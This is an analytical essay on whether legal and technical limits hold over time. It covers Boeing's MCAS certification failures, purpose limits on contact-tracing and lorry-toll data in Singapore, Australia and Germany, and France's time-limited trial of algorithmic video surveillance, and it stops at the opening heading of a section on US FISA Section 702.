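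A failure rated hazardous must have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing's calculation included a factor of one in a thousand for the chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system itself only had to meet a limit of one in ten thousand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this factor is meant for choosing flight tests, not for showing that a system is reliable enough.

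*Certification review* failed partly because it assessed changes separately. For an update to an existing aircraft, the rules required Boeing to assess each change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review. But with MCAS, a sensor failure had a new consequence. The review panel therefore recommended that certification also cover areas that affect a change, not only those the change affects. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, which worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effect.

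The FAA had raised the issue of cumulative effects in connection with pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering them and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, two months before the redesign.

The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. It initially kept approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, then delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have made the design safer.

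More scrutiny of MCAS might have led to an objection, but the design might still not have changed. In February 2019, the same FAA office rejected Boeing's removal of lightning protection from the wings of another plane, the 787. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overturned the rejection a week later.

*Pilot documentation* was airline crews' best chance of learning about MCAS, and the draft flight crew manual described it. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and its managers had identified MCAS as a possible obstacle as early as 2013. About three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove the description from the manual, arguing that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and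 the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-force trigger and 0.6-degree cap | Boeing | They stayed | Partly, through briefings and test flights | Poor handling near a stall | Openly lifted |
| Hazard classification | Boeing, with FAA acceptance | The old rating stood | No, the test data stayed inside Boeing | Redesign, probably a second sensor | Emptied |
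| Certification review | The FAA, which delegated much of it to Boeing | The old assessment stood | Barely, because the documents were fragmented | Delay and extra work | Emptied |
| Pilot documentation | Boeing, with FAA agreement | The description stayed in | No, pilots did not know what was missing | More pilot training | Emptied |

The first result is debatable. Boeing changed MCAS's technical limits at a recorded meeting and says it told regulators, but the formal documents still described the old version. The manual is a different case because the FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from it had an outdated understanding of the system.

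The manual was also the only one of the three limits that lost their force to have a protective default, since the description of MCAS would have stayed in if nobody had asked to remove it. The safety assessment remained valid on paper until somebody chose to reopen it, and Boeing's engineers had plausible reasons not to. Following procedure did not reveal the problem, as in the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no violation of the rules.

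### The limits added after the crashes

In November 2020, the FAA set out the conditions for the plane's return in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). It required new flight-control software, new display software and revised procedures for the crew. Boeing had described three new limits on MCAS in its response to the Indonesian report:

- MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
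- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- The pilots can always override its maximum movement with the control column.

The first limit stops a single faulty sensor from triggering MCAS. If a false reading still triggers MCAS, the second prevents the movements from adding up, and the third leaves the crew enough control to recover without first diagnosing the fault. The new display software also alerts the crew when the sensors disagree, a feature that was previously a purchase option, according to Aviation Today (2020).

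Boeing had used similar limits in an earlier MCAS, on its KC-46 military tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had limited power to lower the nose, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the control column. The 737 MAX version lacked these protections, but Boeing engineers had cited the tanker as one reason for not considering MCAS new on the airliner, and nobody checked whether the limits had carried over.

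The new limits also seem to have little downside. The plane flies without MCAS when the sensors disagree. The review panel saw no unsafe behaviour in high-speed turns with MCAS switched off, although it tested this only briefly in a simulator. The panel also recommended a separate check of how the plane stalls without help from software.

These limits are better designed than the original ones. They are part of a design that Boeing cannot change without regulatory approval, and anyone can read the directive. The default is also protective, because a plane without the required changes may not fly. But there is no public record of anyone trying to loosen these limits, so their result is *never tested*.

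### The 2020 reform law and its deadline

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. It also restricts the delegation of safety-critical findings to manufacturers. For significant changes to existing designs, it directed the FAA to require safety assessments that consider the whole aircraft and realistic pilot reaction times, and to make manufacturers update them after each further significant change, a step Boeing skipped in 2016. This requirement is a kind of re-approval trigger, but it depends on somebody recognising a change as significant.

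The Act also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner model after 27 December 2022 unless its crew-alerting system met current standards, which help pilots tell urgent warnings from minor ones. The 737 MAX had an exemption from parts of those standards. Boeing had argued that the MAX should resemble earlier 737s to avoid confusing pilots who knew them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review rejected the premise that MAX pilots would be experienced 737 pilots. Some airlines that bought the MAX had never owned a 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

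The deadline did not affect models already in service, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still awaiting certification as it approached. Boeing again argued for similarity, saying that different alerting systems within one family of planes would create risks for pilots who flew more than one model. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an extension. In December 2022, Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the Act became law. In return, it required an additional check on angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, first on the MAX 10 and later across the MAX fleet.

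The deadline was strict while it lasted, because the FAA could not have certified either model without action from Congress. In 2020 Boeing still expected to finish both planes in time, but by late 2022 keeping the deadline would have meant redesigning their cockpits or abandoning them. Congress, which had written the rule, changed it by a public vote, so the limit counts as *openly lifted*. Unlike the engineers who widened MCAS's authority, Congress attached new safety requirements to the change.

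## Location data kept for one purpose: Singapore, Australia and Germany

A database of people's movements, like the prescription databases, can be used for a new purpose as soon as a new user gets permission to read it. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, had to redesign MCAS to give it more authority. Police often have good reasons to ask for access, since a record of where people were, or whom they met, can disprove a false alibi or lead to a witness.

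Singapore and Australia collected such records during the Covid-19 pandemic through contact-tracing phone apps, which identified people who had recently been near an infected person. Germany collects them from lorries to charge a road toll. All three governments said they would use the data only for its original purpose. Singapore at first relied on its ministers' word, while Australia and Germany wrote that limit into law.

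### Singapore: a promise that overlooked an existing law

Singapore's TraceTogether app logged which other users a person had been near. By January 2021, participation had reached 78%. Mothership (2021) reported that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's digital programme, called this one of the key reasons Singapore had the virus under control. According to an opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), several ministers had assured the public since at least mid-2020 that the data "would only be used for contact tracing in COVID-19 cases".

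But the police already had a general power to demand data. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes the section of the Criminal Procedure Code that lets an officer order someone with access to computer data to produce a copy if the officer considers the data "necessary or desirable for any investigation". The power covers all data under Singapore's jurisdiction, and no law exempted TraceTogether.

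The conflict became public on 4 January 2021, when a member of parliament asked whether the police would use the data. Tan (2021), a junior home affairs minister, answered that the police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data", for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Giam, an opposition member, writes in *TraceTogether and police investigations* that he asked a follow-up question and was told that contact tracing was the only use apart from criminal investigations and protecting public safety and security. The app's operators changed its privacy statement the same day. The police could also get data from the national check-in system and from a tracing device for migrant workers, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

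A day later, Balakrishnan made an unscheduled statement. The police had already used contact-tracing data once, in a murder investigation, according to press coverage reposted by the blog ifonlysingaporeans (2021). Balakrishnan also told parliament that he had forgotten about the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his assurances. One minister could easily have forgotten, but it is harder to explain why nobody else in the government corrected him for months, as the opposition speech pointed out.

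A bill would probably have exposed the problem much earlier, because drafters have to work out how a new law fits with existing ones. The promise was also weak because ministers made it, while the Code leaves the decision to individual police officers. Under the Code, an officer investigating a murder had no reason to treat this database differently from any other.

The government first responded with a narrower promise. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said the police would use the data only for serious offences. He conceded that this requirement was "not in the legislation" and that the restriction would depend on police discretion. Three days later the government admitted its error and promised a law in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a notice from MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy. Must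 Share News' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* reported that the law would limit police use to seven categories of serious offence. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) records that the government brought the bill to parliament on 1 February under an urgent procedure.

The law allowed more than the original promise, since a murder investigation would presumably qualify, but it removed officers' discretion to request the data for lesser crimes. The original assurance counts as *emptied*. The police had access the whole time and used it at least once before ministers corrected themselves, so the assurance probably never constrained them. The later law counts as *never tested*, because there is no public record of an officer being refused data for a lesser crime. Singapore later shut the system down and deleted users' data, which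 left little time for such a request.

### Australia: a strict law around an app of little use

Australia launched its voluntary app, COVIDSafe, on 27 April 2020. By 16 May the country's privacy regulator had new powers to supervise it, according to the information commissioner's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2021* (Falk, 2021). These powers came with an amendment to the Privacy Act that made unauthorised use of the app's data a crime, barred the police from using the data in ordinary investigations, and required the government to delete it when the app ended.

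The amendment also regulated how the data could move. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) advised state health authorities that they needed a person's consent before uploading data about that person's contacts. The data "must be stored on a database in Australia", including any copy that a state authority downloaded. A breach by a state authority triggered Australia's data breach notification rules, and the commissioner could inspect the authorities' practices.

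Every six months, the commissioner published a report that included findings from the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies. The first review found that agencies had picked up some of the app's data while lawfully collecting other data. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* gives executing a warrant as an example. If an agency copies everything on a suspect's phone, it may also copy the app's records. The Privacy Act permitted this where the agency could not practicably avoid it.

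The inspector-general found no evidence that any agency had deliberately targeted, decrypted, accessed or used the data. The OAIC reported the same finding for the six months to May 2022. Information Age reported that the agencies were also taking reasonable steps to quarantine the data.

These reviews are better evidence than an absence of reported misuse would have been, because an official who oversees the agencies had looked for it. The public also learned from them about the incidental collection, which the agencies were very unlikely to announce themselves. In Singapore, the public learned about the murder investigation only after a member of parliament happened to ask the right question.

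Still, the reviews don't show that the ban stopped anyone. Information Age reported that the app had picked up 779 cases. The commissioner's office received only 14 enquiries about it in the six months to May 2021. An investigator tracing a suspect's movements would probably have done better with ordinary phone records. The government ended the app in 2022, and the police ban counts as *never tested*.

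### Germany: what the lorry toll records

Germany's toll depends on knowing which roads a lorry has used. An on-board unit determines the lorry's position, and a data centre calculates the charge for each stretch of road. The operator matches the charge to a customer by number plate and sends the haulier a monthly statement, according to Toll Collect's *Die Mautabrechnung*. Hauliers can also book a route in advance. Gantries over the road photograph passing vehicles to catch hauliers who don't pay.

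*Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a legal opinion by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists the data that the lorry toll system produces. The billing records contain the route, place, time and number plate. The enforcement records can add the driver's name and a picture of the vehicle, and a photograph of the cab may happen to show a passenger. Together, these records would let someone reconstruct the movements of a lorry or its driver.

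The law requires prompt deletion in most cases but allows the operator or the authorities to keep some records for three to six years. Lorry drivers can't avoid the system by declining to install an app. The opinion treats this compulsion as important because Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires the legislature to define a precise purpose for personal data that the state forces people to provide.

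### A stolen lorry and an extra sentence

Germany's original toll act, passed in 2002, said that data from charging and enforcing the toll could be used "exclusively for these purposes". But in August 2003, after the theft of a container lorry fitted with a toll unit, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of the system's data. The court read the purpose limit narrowly, in the light of rules in the Code of Criminal Procedure about access to telecommunications data.

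The federal data protection commissioner asked parliament to clarify the act, and parliament did so in 2004. It kept the rule that the data could be used only for the act's purposes and added a sentence, here in translation: "Transfer, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions is impermissible."

The added sentence matters because a purpose limit can leave open what happens when a different law gives someone a right to the data. The Gummersbach court settled that question by applying the Code of Criminal Procedure, much as Singapore's police could rely on their own code. After 2004, the added sentence left no such gap. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste considered whether prosecutors could still get the data through Germany's general data protection act, which allows authorities to pass on personal data for prosecuting crimes. They concluded that prosecutors could not, because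 the toll act was more specific and had been amended more recently, and either reason gave it priority under the usual rules of interpretation.

A harder case than a stolen lorry arose soon after the wording changed. In 2005, the ban kept prosecutors from using toll data to investigate a driver who had used a lorry to kill someone. The case drew understandable public criticism, since the state held records that might help solve a killing and the ban might be protecting the killer.

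The opinion took this objection seriously, because the German state has a constitutional duty to prosecute crimes and privacy is not an absolute right. It said the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only possible way to solve a capital crime. A court would then normally look for a reading of the law that avoids the conflict. But courts may not do so against a law's wording and the clear intention of the legislature, and in 2004 parliament had made both very plain. The opinion found too little evidence that investigators in the 2005 case had no other options, so it saw no sufficient reason to doubt the ban. It did suggest that parliament consider bringing the toll act closer to the general data protection act, which would have allowed the data to be used for prosecutions.

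While the original toll act was still in force, the federal interior minister also announced that his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the purpose limit. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the toll system's legal basis only on condition that the limit applied. If so, the limit helped the toll to pass, as Volokh's argument about reliable limits would predict, and removing it would have broken the bargain.

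A new toll act replaced the original one in 2011 and kept the ban. In 2017 Germany's justice ministers discussed using toll data for prosecutions, but the ban stayed in place. *Mautdaten*, a page on a site linked to the liberal FDP party, calls the idea unconstitutional and a breach of promise. It also reports a warning against rushing such a change, "because ultimately fundamental rights are at stake" (translated).

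### An exception with an end date

Germany eventually relaxed the ban slightly, for inspectors enforcing European Union rules on *cabotage* but not for the police. Cabotage is the carriage of goods within one country by a haulier based in another, and the rules restrict it. Inspectors who suspect a violation need to know when the lorry entered Germany, and the toll system often has that information.

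In May 2021 the German parliament's transport committee recommended an exception in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). If the authority that monitors road haulage suspected a cabotage violation, it could look up the first stretch of toll road a lorry had used after entering the country and the last before leaving. It could use these records only to establish where and when the lorry had crossed the border, and only until 31 December 2025. The two governing parties supported the exception, arguing that inspectors could hardly check the rules without it and that cabotage fraud hurt honest firms. The amending law passed that June.

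This was a sunset clause, a device with a much longer record in US surveillance law. When the German clause was about to expire, parliament amended the toll act in many places but did not extend the cabotage exception. A toll exemption for zero-emission lorries was due to end on the same day, and the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), published on 1 December 2025, extended it until June 2031. The act did not change the two sentences of the ban.

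The German hauliers' association BGL sent its position on the draft law to the transport ministry and members of parliament in August 2025. Its aims for the law included opening toll data for cabotage checks, according to the Lobbyregister's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026), an entry in the parliament's register of lobbying. The account of the committee's debate in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2025) covers electric lorries, road funding and a new toll app, but not this request. Lawmakers may have rejected it, or they may not have cared enough to act, but the result was the same either way because the law contained an end date.

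The ban appears to be intact in 2026. The December 2025 law did not change it, and in July 2026 the hauliers' association still listed opening toll data for cabotage checks among its aims, which suggests that the police did not have access to the data.

### More data under the same ban

A system can collect more data for its permitted purpose even when other uses are banned, and Germany's toll has grown considerably. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023), a government bill, proposed extending the toll to most vehicles above 3.5 tonnes from July 2024, lowering the threshold from 7.5 tonnes. The December 2025 law then let inspectors read more data from certain on-board devices. They can now see every change in a device's operating status over the previous ten hours, with its time and place, whereas the 2023 bill listed only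 the previous three states.

The 2023 bill also proposed a looser rule for purposes unrelated to the toll, such as measuring how full lorry parks were. Until then, others could use the data only in anonymous form. The bill would also allow *pseudonymised* data, in which a code replaces the vehicle's identity. Counting parked lorries doesn't require identifying drivers, but someone with the key can turn a code back into an identity. Even without the key, a code that stays the same can link one lorry's journeys together. The risk therefore depends on how often the codes change and who holds the key.

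None of this gives the police access, so the ban on police use has held. But it makes the database more valuable to anyone who later persuades parliament to lift the ban, like the installed street cameras in Volokh's example.

### How much the legal form explains

| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
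| Singapore: ministers' assurance | Ministers, while the police could already bypass it | Police access continued | No, until a question in parliament | Lost evidence in serious cases | Emptied |
| Singapore: 2021 law | Parliament | The restriction stayed | Little sign of regular public reporting | Lost evidence in lesser cases | Never tested |
| Australia: COVIDSafe law | Parliament | The ban stayed | Partly, through six-monthly reports | Low, because the data had little value | Never tested |
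| Germany: original purpose limit | Parliament, though a court could narrow it | The limit stayed, with a gap | Yes, once a court order became known | Lost evidence, such as the route of a stolen lorry | Emptied |
| Germany: ban since 2004 | Parliament | The ban stayed | Partly, if the data turned up in a prosecution | Lost evidence, even about a killing | Refused-and-held against the police; openly lifted for cabotage until the end of 2025 |
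| Germany: end date of the cabotage exception | Parliament | The exception ended | Yes, in the published law | Weaker checks on foreign hauliers | Refused-and-held, on thin evidence |

Comparing Singapore's promise with Australia's statute doesn't show that statutes work better, because the two countries differed in too many other ways. Singapore's app had much higher participation, and its police wanted the data in at least one case. Australia's app identified few contacts, so its police might have left its data alone even without a law.

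Germany offers a better comparison because the system stayed the same while the wording of the purpose limit changed. In 2003 the limit failed when a court granted investigators an order for data to find a stolen lorry. In 2005 the amended limit kept police from using the data in a homicide case, where the argument for access was far stronger. Two cases aren't enough to prove that the new wording made the difference, and another court might have refused the 2003 order. But neither weak demand nor a short-lived system can explain why the police went without the data in 2005.

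The German comparison also suggests that putting a purpose limit in a statute is not enough. Germany had one in 2003, and it failed in much the same way as Singapore's promise. Both stated what the data was for, but neither dealt with the criminal procedure laws that gave investigators a claim to it. The wording that held was a ban on access *under other laws*. Anyone who writes a purpose limit should look for existing powers that could defeat it and exclude them by name or as a class.

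A statute still has advantages over a promise, because it binds police officers who never made the promise and can be changed only by a public vote in parliament. But that change can come quickly. Singapore's government brought its restriction to parliament within a month of the first disclosure, and parliament could loosen it quickly too. Germany's constitution makes it harder to remove a restriction completely, because the state must define the purpose of data it compels people to provide. Even there, the research service thought parliament could allow some use of the data in prosecutions.

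The pandemic apps ran for only a few years, and interest in their data could fade along with the emergency. Germany's ban has had to survive a new challenge every few years for two decades, including a killing, an interior minister's bill, a debate among justice ministers and a campaign by hauliers. That makes its record more impressive, but it also shows how much a permanent database depends on its limits continuing to hold. Germany's toll produces new records every day, while the police had nothing left to request once Singapore and Australia had deleted their data.

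## AI video surveillance in France: an Olympic experiment with an end date

Unlike the pandemic apps, most of the cameras that France used to protect the 2024 Paris Olympics predated the event and would remain after it. Parliament therefore set an end date for the detection software that it allowed the police to run on the cameras' images. The law of 19 May 2023 authorised the software as an experiment until 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it, but France's Constitutional Council struck down the extension, and the power lapsed for almost a year. In 2026 parliament extended the experiment twice, first to the end of 2027 and then to the end of 2030.

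### What the 2023 law allowed

Large surveillance networks have far more cameras than people to watch them. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the official evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux. The software analyses live images and alerts an operator when it detects one of eight listed events, such as a person entering a closed area. The operator then looks at the image and decides whether to send anyone.

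The law allowed AI video surveillance only to secure sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It covered the venues, their surroundings and the transport serving them. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each deployment, for a month at a time. The law banned facial recognition, other biometric techniques and links to other personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution.

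The interior ministry chose the software and added its own restrictions. *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by the French Senate's law committee, records that the ministry decided not to analyse drone footage or use software that keeps learning after installation.

France had the debate that Koops found missing from function creep, at least at the start. In 2022 the data protection authority, CNIL, said that such software changed the degree and nature of street surveillance, and that parliament should therefore decide on it. The law required an evaluation before the end date, and Belluco, Regol and colleagues (2023) persuaded a committee of the lower house, through *Amendement n° CL201*, to require that it be published online. Some critics doubted from the beginning that the trial was a real test. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called it a "pseudo-experiment"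 in April 2023, before the law took effect.

### What the software detected

The Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part. They used the software 47 times, at about 30 events and on about 800 cameras, at a total cost of roughly €0.9 million. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the other three used software from Wintics.

The table gives the main figures from the Comité d'évaluation. The Paris police figures come from the Paralympics, the RATP figures from the Olympics, and the SNCF figures from 56 days of use at six events.

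| Event | What the operators recorded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | SNCF: 660 correct alerts, 233 false. RATP: 1,222 correct, 324 false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | Paris police: 401 alerts, 42 false. RATP: 305 correct, 41 false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police: 2 alerts, none false | Uncertain |
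| Abandoned objects | SNCF: 206 correct, 423 false. RATP: 42 correct, 151 false | Uneven |
| Weapons | Cannes only: many false alarms, fewer in later tests | Uneven |
| Fire | Paris police: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very poor |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police dropped it after early tests | Very poor |

Correct alerts were often useless. During the Olympics, SNCF's software correctly identified 102 unattended objects, but 81 of them were cleaning equipment. RATP recorded 1,569 correct alerts in the same period and passed 14 of them to its control room for possible action. At the Cannes film festival, the software produced 37,194 alerts. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

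The software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects, a more troubling error than misidentifying a bucket. The ban on identifying people also meant that the software could not tell a bag's owner from a passer-by, so it could fail to raise an alert if anyone else stood near an abandoned bag.

The figures give little information about what the software missed. Measuring that requires someone to watch the same images and count the events that produced no alert, which the operators rarely did. The Paris police ran no such tests on their own initiative. At one Paralympic site, the committee asked them to check whether the software had missed any police patrols entering a restricted area, and they found that it had not. The low false-alarm rates depend partly on the settings. RATP set its threshold for crowd movement so high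 that the software produced no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics.

The software led to very few interventions that would not have happened otherwise. The Paris police made one, SNCF made seven, and RATP reported "a few" without giving a number. Cannes sent officers to check one suspected weapon, which turned out to be a blunt sword won at a funfair.

The Games were a poor test, however, because police, soldiers and volunteers already covered most sites. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, a large site with few permanent patrols. RATP also halved its response time after an alert. Most other events lasted only two or three days, which left little time to adjust the settings.

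The committee judged the software's practical value "limited but real" and found that the trial, as designed and run, did not infringe civil liberties. CNIL's inspectors told the Sénat that operators had used the software only for the permitted purposes. The one procedural breach on record was a minor one in which the Paris police published an authorisation five days after they had begun using the software under it. The committee left politicians to decide whether to end the scheme, extend it or make it permanent.

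### The first extension fails

The Sénat published its review on 19 February 2025, less than six weeks before the end date. The Sénat relied largely on the committee's data and concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the software or giving it up. It therefore recommended a longer trial, which all four users also wanted.

Parliament added an extension of the experiment to a bill on transport security. The French constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link to the bill. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, found no such link and struck the extension down on 24 April 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the software, described the decision in a submission on a later law.

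By then the original power had expired. The Council had objected to how parliament passed the extension, not to the surveillance, so parliament could pass the same extension again in a suitable bill. That took until 20 March 2026, which left the police without legal authority to use the software for 354 days.

The new bill concerned the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. A member who had held hearings on it told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that time had run short in 2024, with the video trial as one of the two main examples. An earlier Assemblée nationale report had also called it premature to judge the software, and treated this as a reason to continue the trial. La Quadrature du Net regarded the Games as a pretext. The law extended the trial to 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games. That date would suit a trial meant to inform a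 later decision about the Games, but it makes little sense as security for them.

### The Ripost law

On 20 May 2026, before the results were in and only two months after the new end date became law, the Sénat (2026) debated moving it again. The proposal, article 19 of a public-order bill known as Ripost, would extend the trial to 31 December 2030 and widen its scope. The bill also covered illegal raves and dangerous driving.

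Opponents won the first vote in the lower house in June, when K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026) persuaded the law committee to delete the article through *Amendement n° CL513*. They argued that the evaluation had found a partial failure, and cited the false alerts about homeless people. They also said that no public or scientific evidence showed that the technology worked, and that automated analysis changed the nature of a camera and required a major democratic debate.

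The government restored the article with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). It argued that the trial needed to run more often and in more varied settings to produce useful lessons, and that the wider scope followed a recommendation in the Sénat's review. The new scope would include political events, such as an international summit, and places at risk, such as a tourist site. The government cited no incident during the lapse that the software might have prevented.

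It also said that the amendment strictly preserved the software's purposes, but this is debatable. In the 2023 law, the purpose was to secure certain events, which qualified based on their risk of terrorism or serious harm. In the new text, the purpose is to prevent those risks, at events and in other settings. This is close to what Koops means by an imperceptible change, since the same words about terrorism and serious harm now justify surveillance where no event is taking place.

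The text that a joint committee of both houses sent to the Assemblée nationale (2026) on 21 July made several other changes:

- The interior minister draws up the list of buildings and public places where the police may use the software.
- At places with a permanent risk, an authorisation lasts as long as the permit for the cameras themselves. At places with a temporary risk, it lasts up to three months and is renewable.
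- Alerts may go to any "competent security services" (translated), whereas the 2023 law listed the services by name.

The one-month authorisation still applies to events, and any authorisation must end if its conditions no longer apply. The Sénat's review had recommended allowing use outside large events, but only in clearly defined areas and for strictly proportionate purposes. It had also recommended a legal guarantee of the evaluation committee's independence, but Article 19 changed only the date in the law's evaluation clause.

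On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law but struck down several provisions, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported. One would have let police officers appear under pseudonyms in legal proceedings. The Council found its scope too imprecise, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). Decision 2026-915 DC left the video extension in place, and it became article 50 of law 2026-798. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) confirms the extension to 2030 and quotes the clause on buildings and public places, whose wording matches the joint committee's text.

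La Quadrature du Net calls the whole sequence a "strategy of small steps" (translated) that makes the software part of everyday life and prevents a real public debate. It points out that the authorities had already found the required level of risk at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches, so "particularly exposed" may exclude very little. It also warns that repeated three-month authorisations could make the surveillance almost permanent. The joint committee's text does not require renewal every three months for places with a permanent risk.

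The complaint about debate is only partly fair, since Parliament discussed the software repeatedly and in public, and a committee voted to stop the extension. But by 2026 the question had changed from whether France should have such software to whether an existing trial should run longer and in more places. Volokh's equal-treatment mechanism also made it easier to extend the software to more kinds of events, since it is hard to explain why the police may use it to protect a concert but not a summit. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale sought to exclude political and trade-union demonstrations, but the joint committee's text did not exclude them.

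### Software outside the trial

The end date applied only to authorised use, and some of the software was older than the law. The Sénat said the 2023 law gave a framework to practices of uncertain legality already under way in towns and transport companies. The Comité d'évaluation names Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes among the towns that had "safe city" projects before the law, through which many systems were bought. Cannes was the only town to join the official trial.

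Buying software doesn't prove that a town used it illegally. The best-documented breaches concern BriefCam, a program that searches recorded footage. French law allows such searches in criminal investigations, under a separate set of rules. In December 2024, CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six towns to correct breaches in how they used it. CNIL had also learned that the police used BriefCam's facial recognition in one investigation.

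These cases support the claim that some towns broke the rules on video analysis, but they do not show that any town ran live detection without authority after 2023 or during the lapse. The official evaluation could not determine whether any did, because it covered only the systems in the trial. Software in shops is more concerning. La Quadrature du Net reports that shops continue to install programs that look for suspicious movements, although France's highest administrative court and CNIL have found them illegal. The joint committee rejected an amendment to legalise these programs, but the rejection has little effect if shops use them anyway.

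### What the end date achieved

| Limit | Who could remove it | If nobody acted | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End date of 31 March 2025 | Parliament, in a suitable bill | The power ended | Partly, because authorised use required a published order | Apparently low, with few interventions | Refused-and-held for almost a year, then openly lifted |
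| End date of 31 December 2027 | Parliament | The power would have ended | Partly, as above | Less testing before the 2030 Games | Openly lifted |
| Restriction to large events | Parliament | It stayed | Partly, as above | Short tests in unusual conditions | Openly lifted |
| Ban on facial recognition in the trial | Parliament | It stayed | Partly, through CNIL inspections | Worse detection of abandoned objects | Never tested |

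The first end date held despite an attempt to extend it, in large part because of a rule unrelated to surveillance. If parliament had chosen a more suitable bill, the interruption would probably have lasted a few weeks at most. The automatic expiry still mattered a great deal, because if the power had continued until parliament repealed it, the Council's ruling would have changed nothing for the police.

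The end date also forced the government to make its case again and gave the public an evaluation to argue about. K/Bidi and Faucillon relied on that evaluation when they won the committee vote. Without a deadline, the Paris police and the transport operators would have had little reason to publish figures showing how seldom the software helped.

But the law did not say what result would end the trial. Both houses treated inconclusive evidence as a reason to continue, and evidence that the software worked would presumably have been a reason to make it permanent. Only clear evidence of failure or harm was likely to end the trial. Most of the data was collected by the organisations that wanted to keep the software. The Paris police compiled no performance statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the system. NASA's reviewers had similarly depended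 on the project groups whose work they were checking.

The Sénat had a good argument for the first extension, because abandoning the software after an unrepresentative test would also have been arbitrary. The Ripost extension is much harder to justify on those grounds. The March 2026 law had just allowed another 21 months of testing, and parliament added three years and new places before anyone had evaluated the results. Parliament could have kept the 2027 date, required operators to measure missed events and made any wider use depend on the findings.

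## US surveillance law and the record of sunset clauses

French police lost the power to run video surveillance software when the country's experiment with it reached its end date in 2025. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a much larger surveillance power, expired on 12 June 2026, but the agencies that used it carried on as before. Congress has attached an end date every time it has passed or renewed Section 702, so the section's history shows what legislators do when a power they find useful is about to expire.

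### What Section 702 allows

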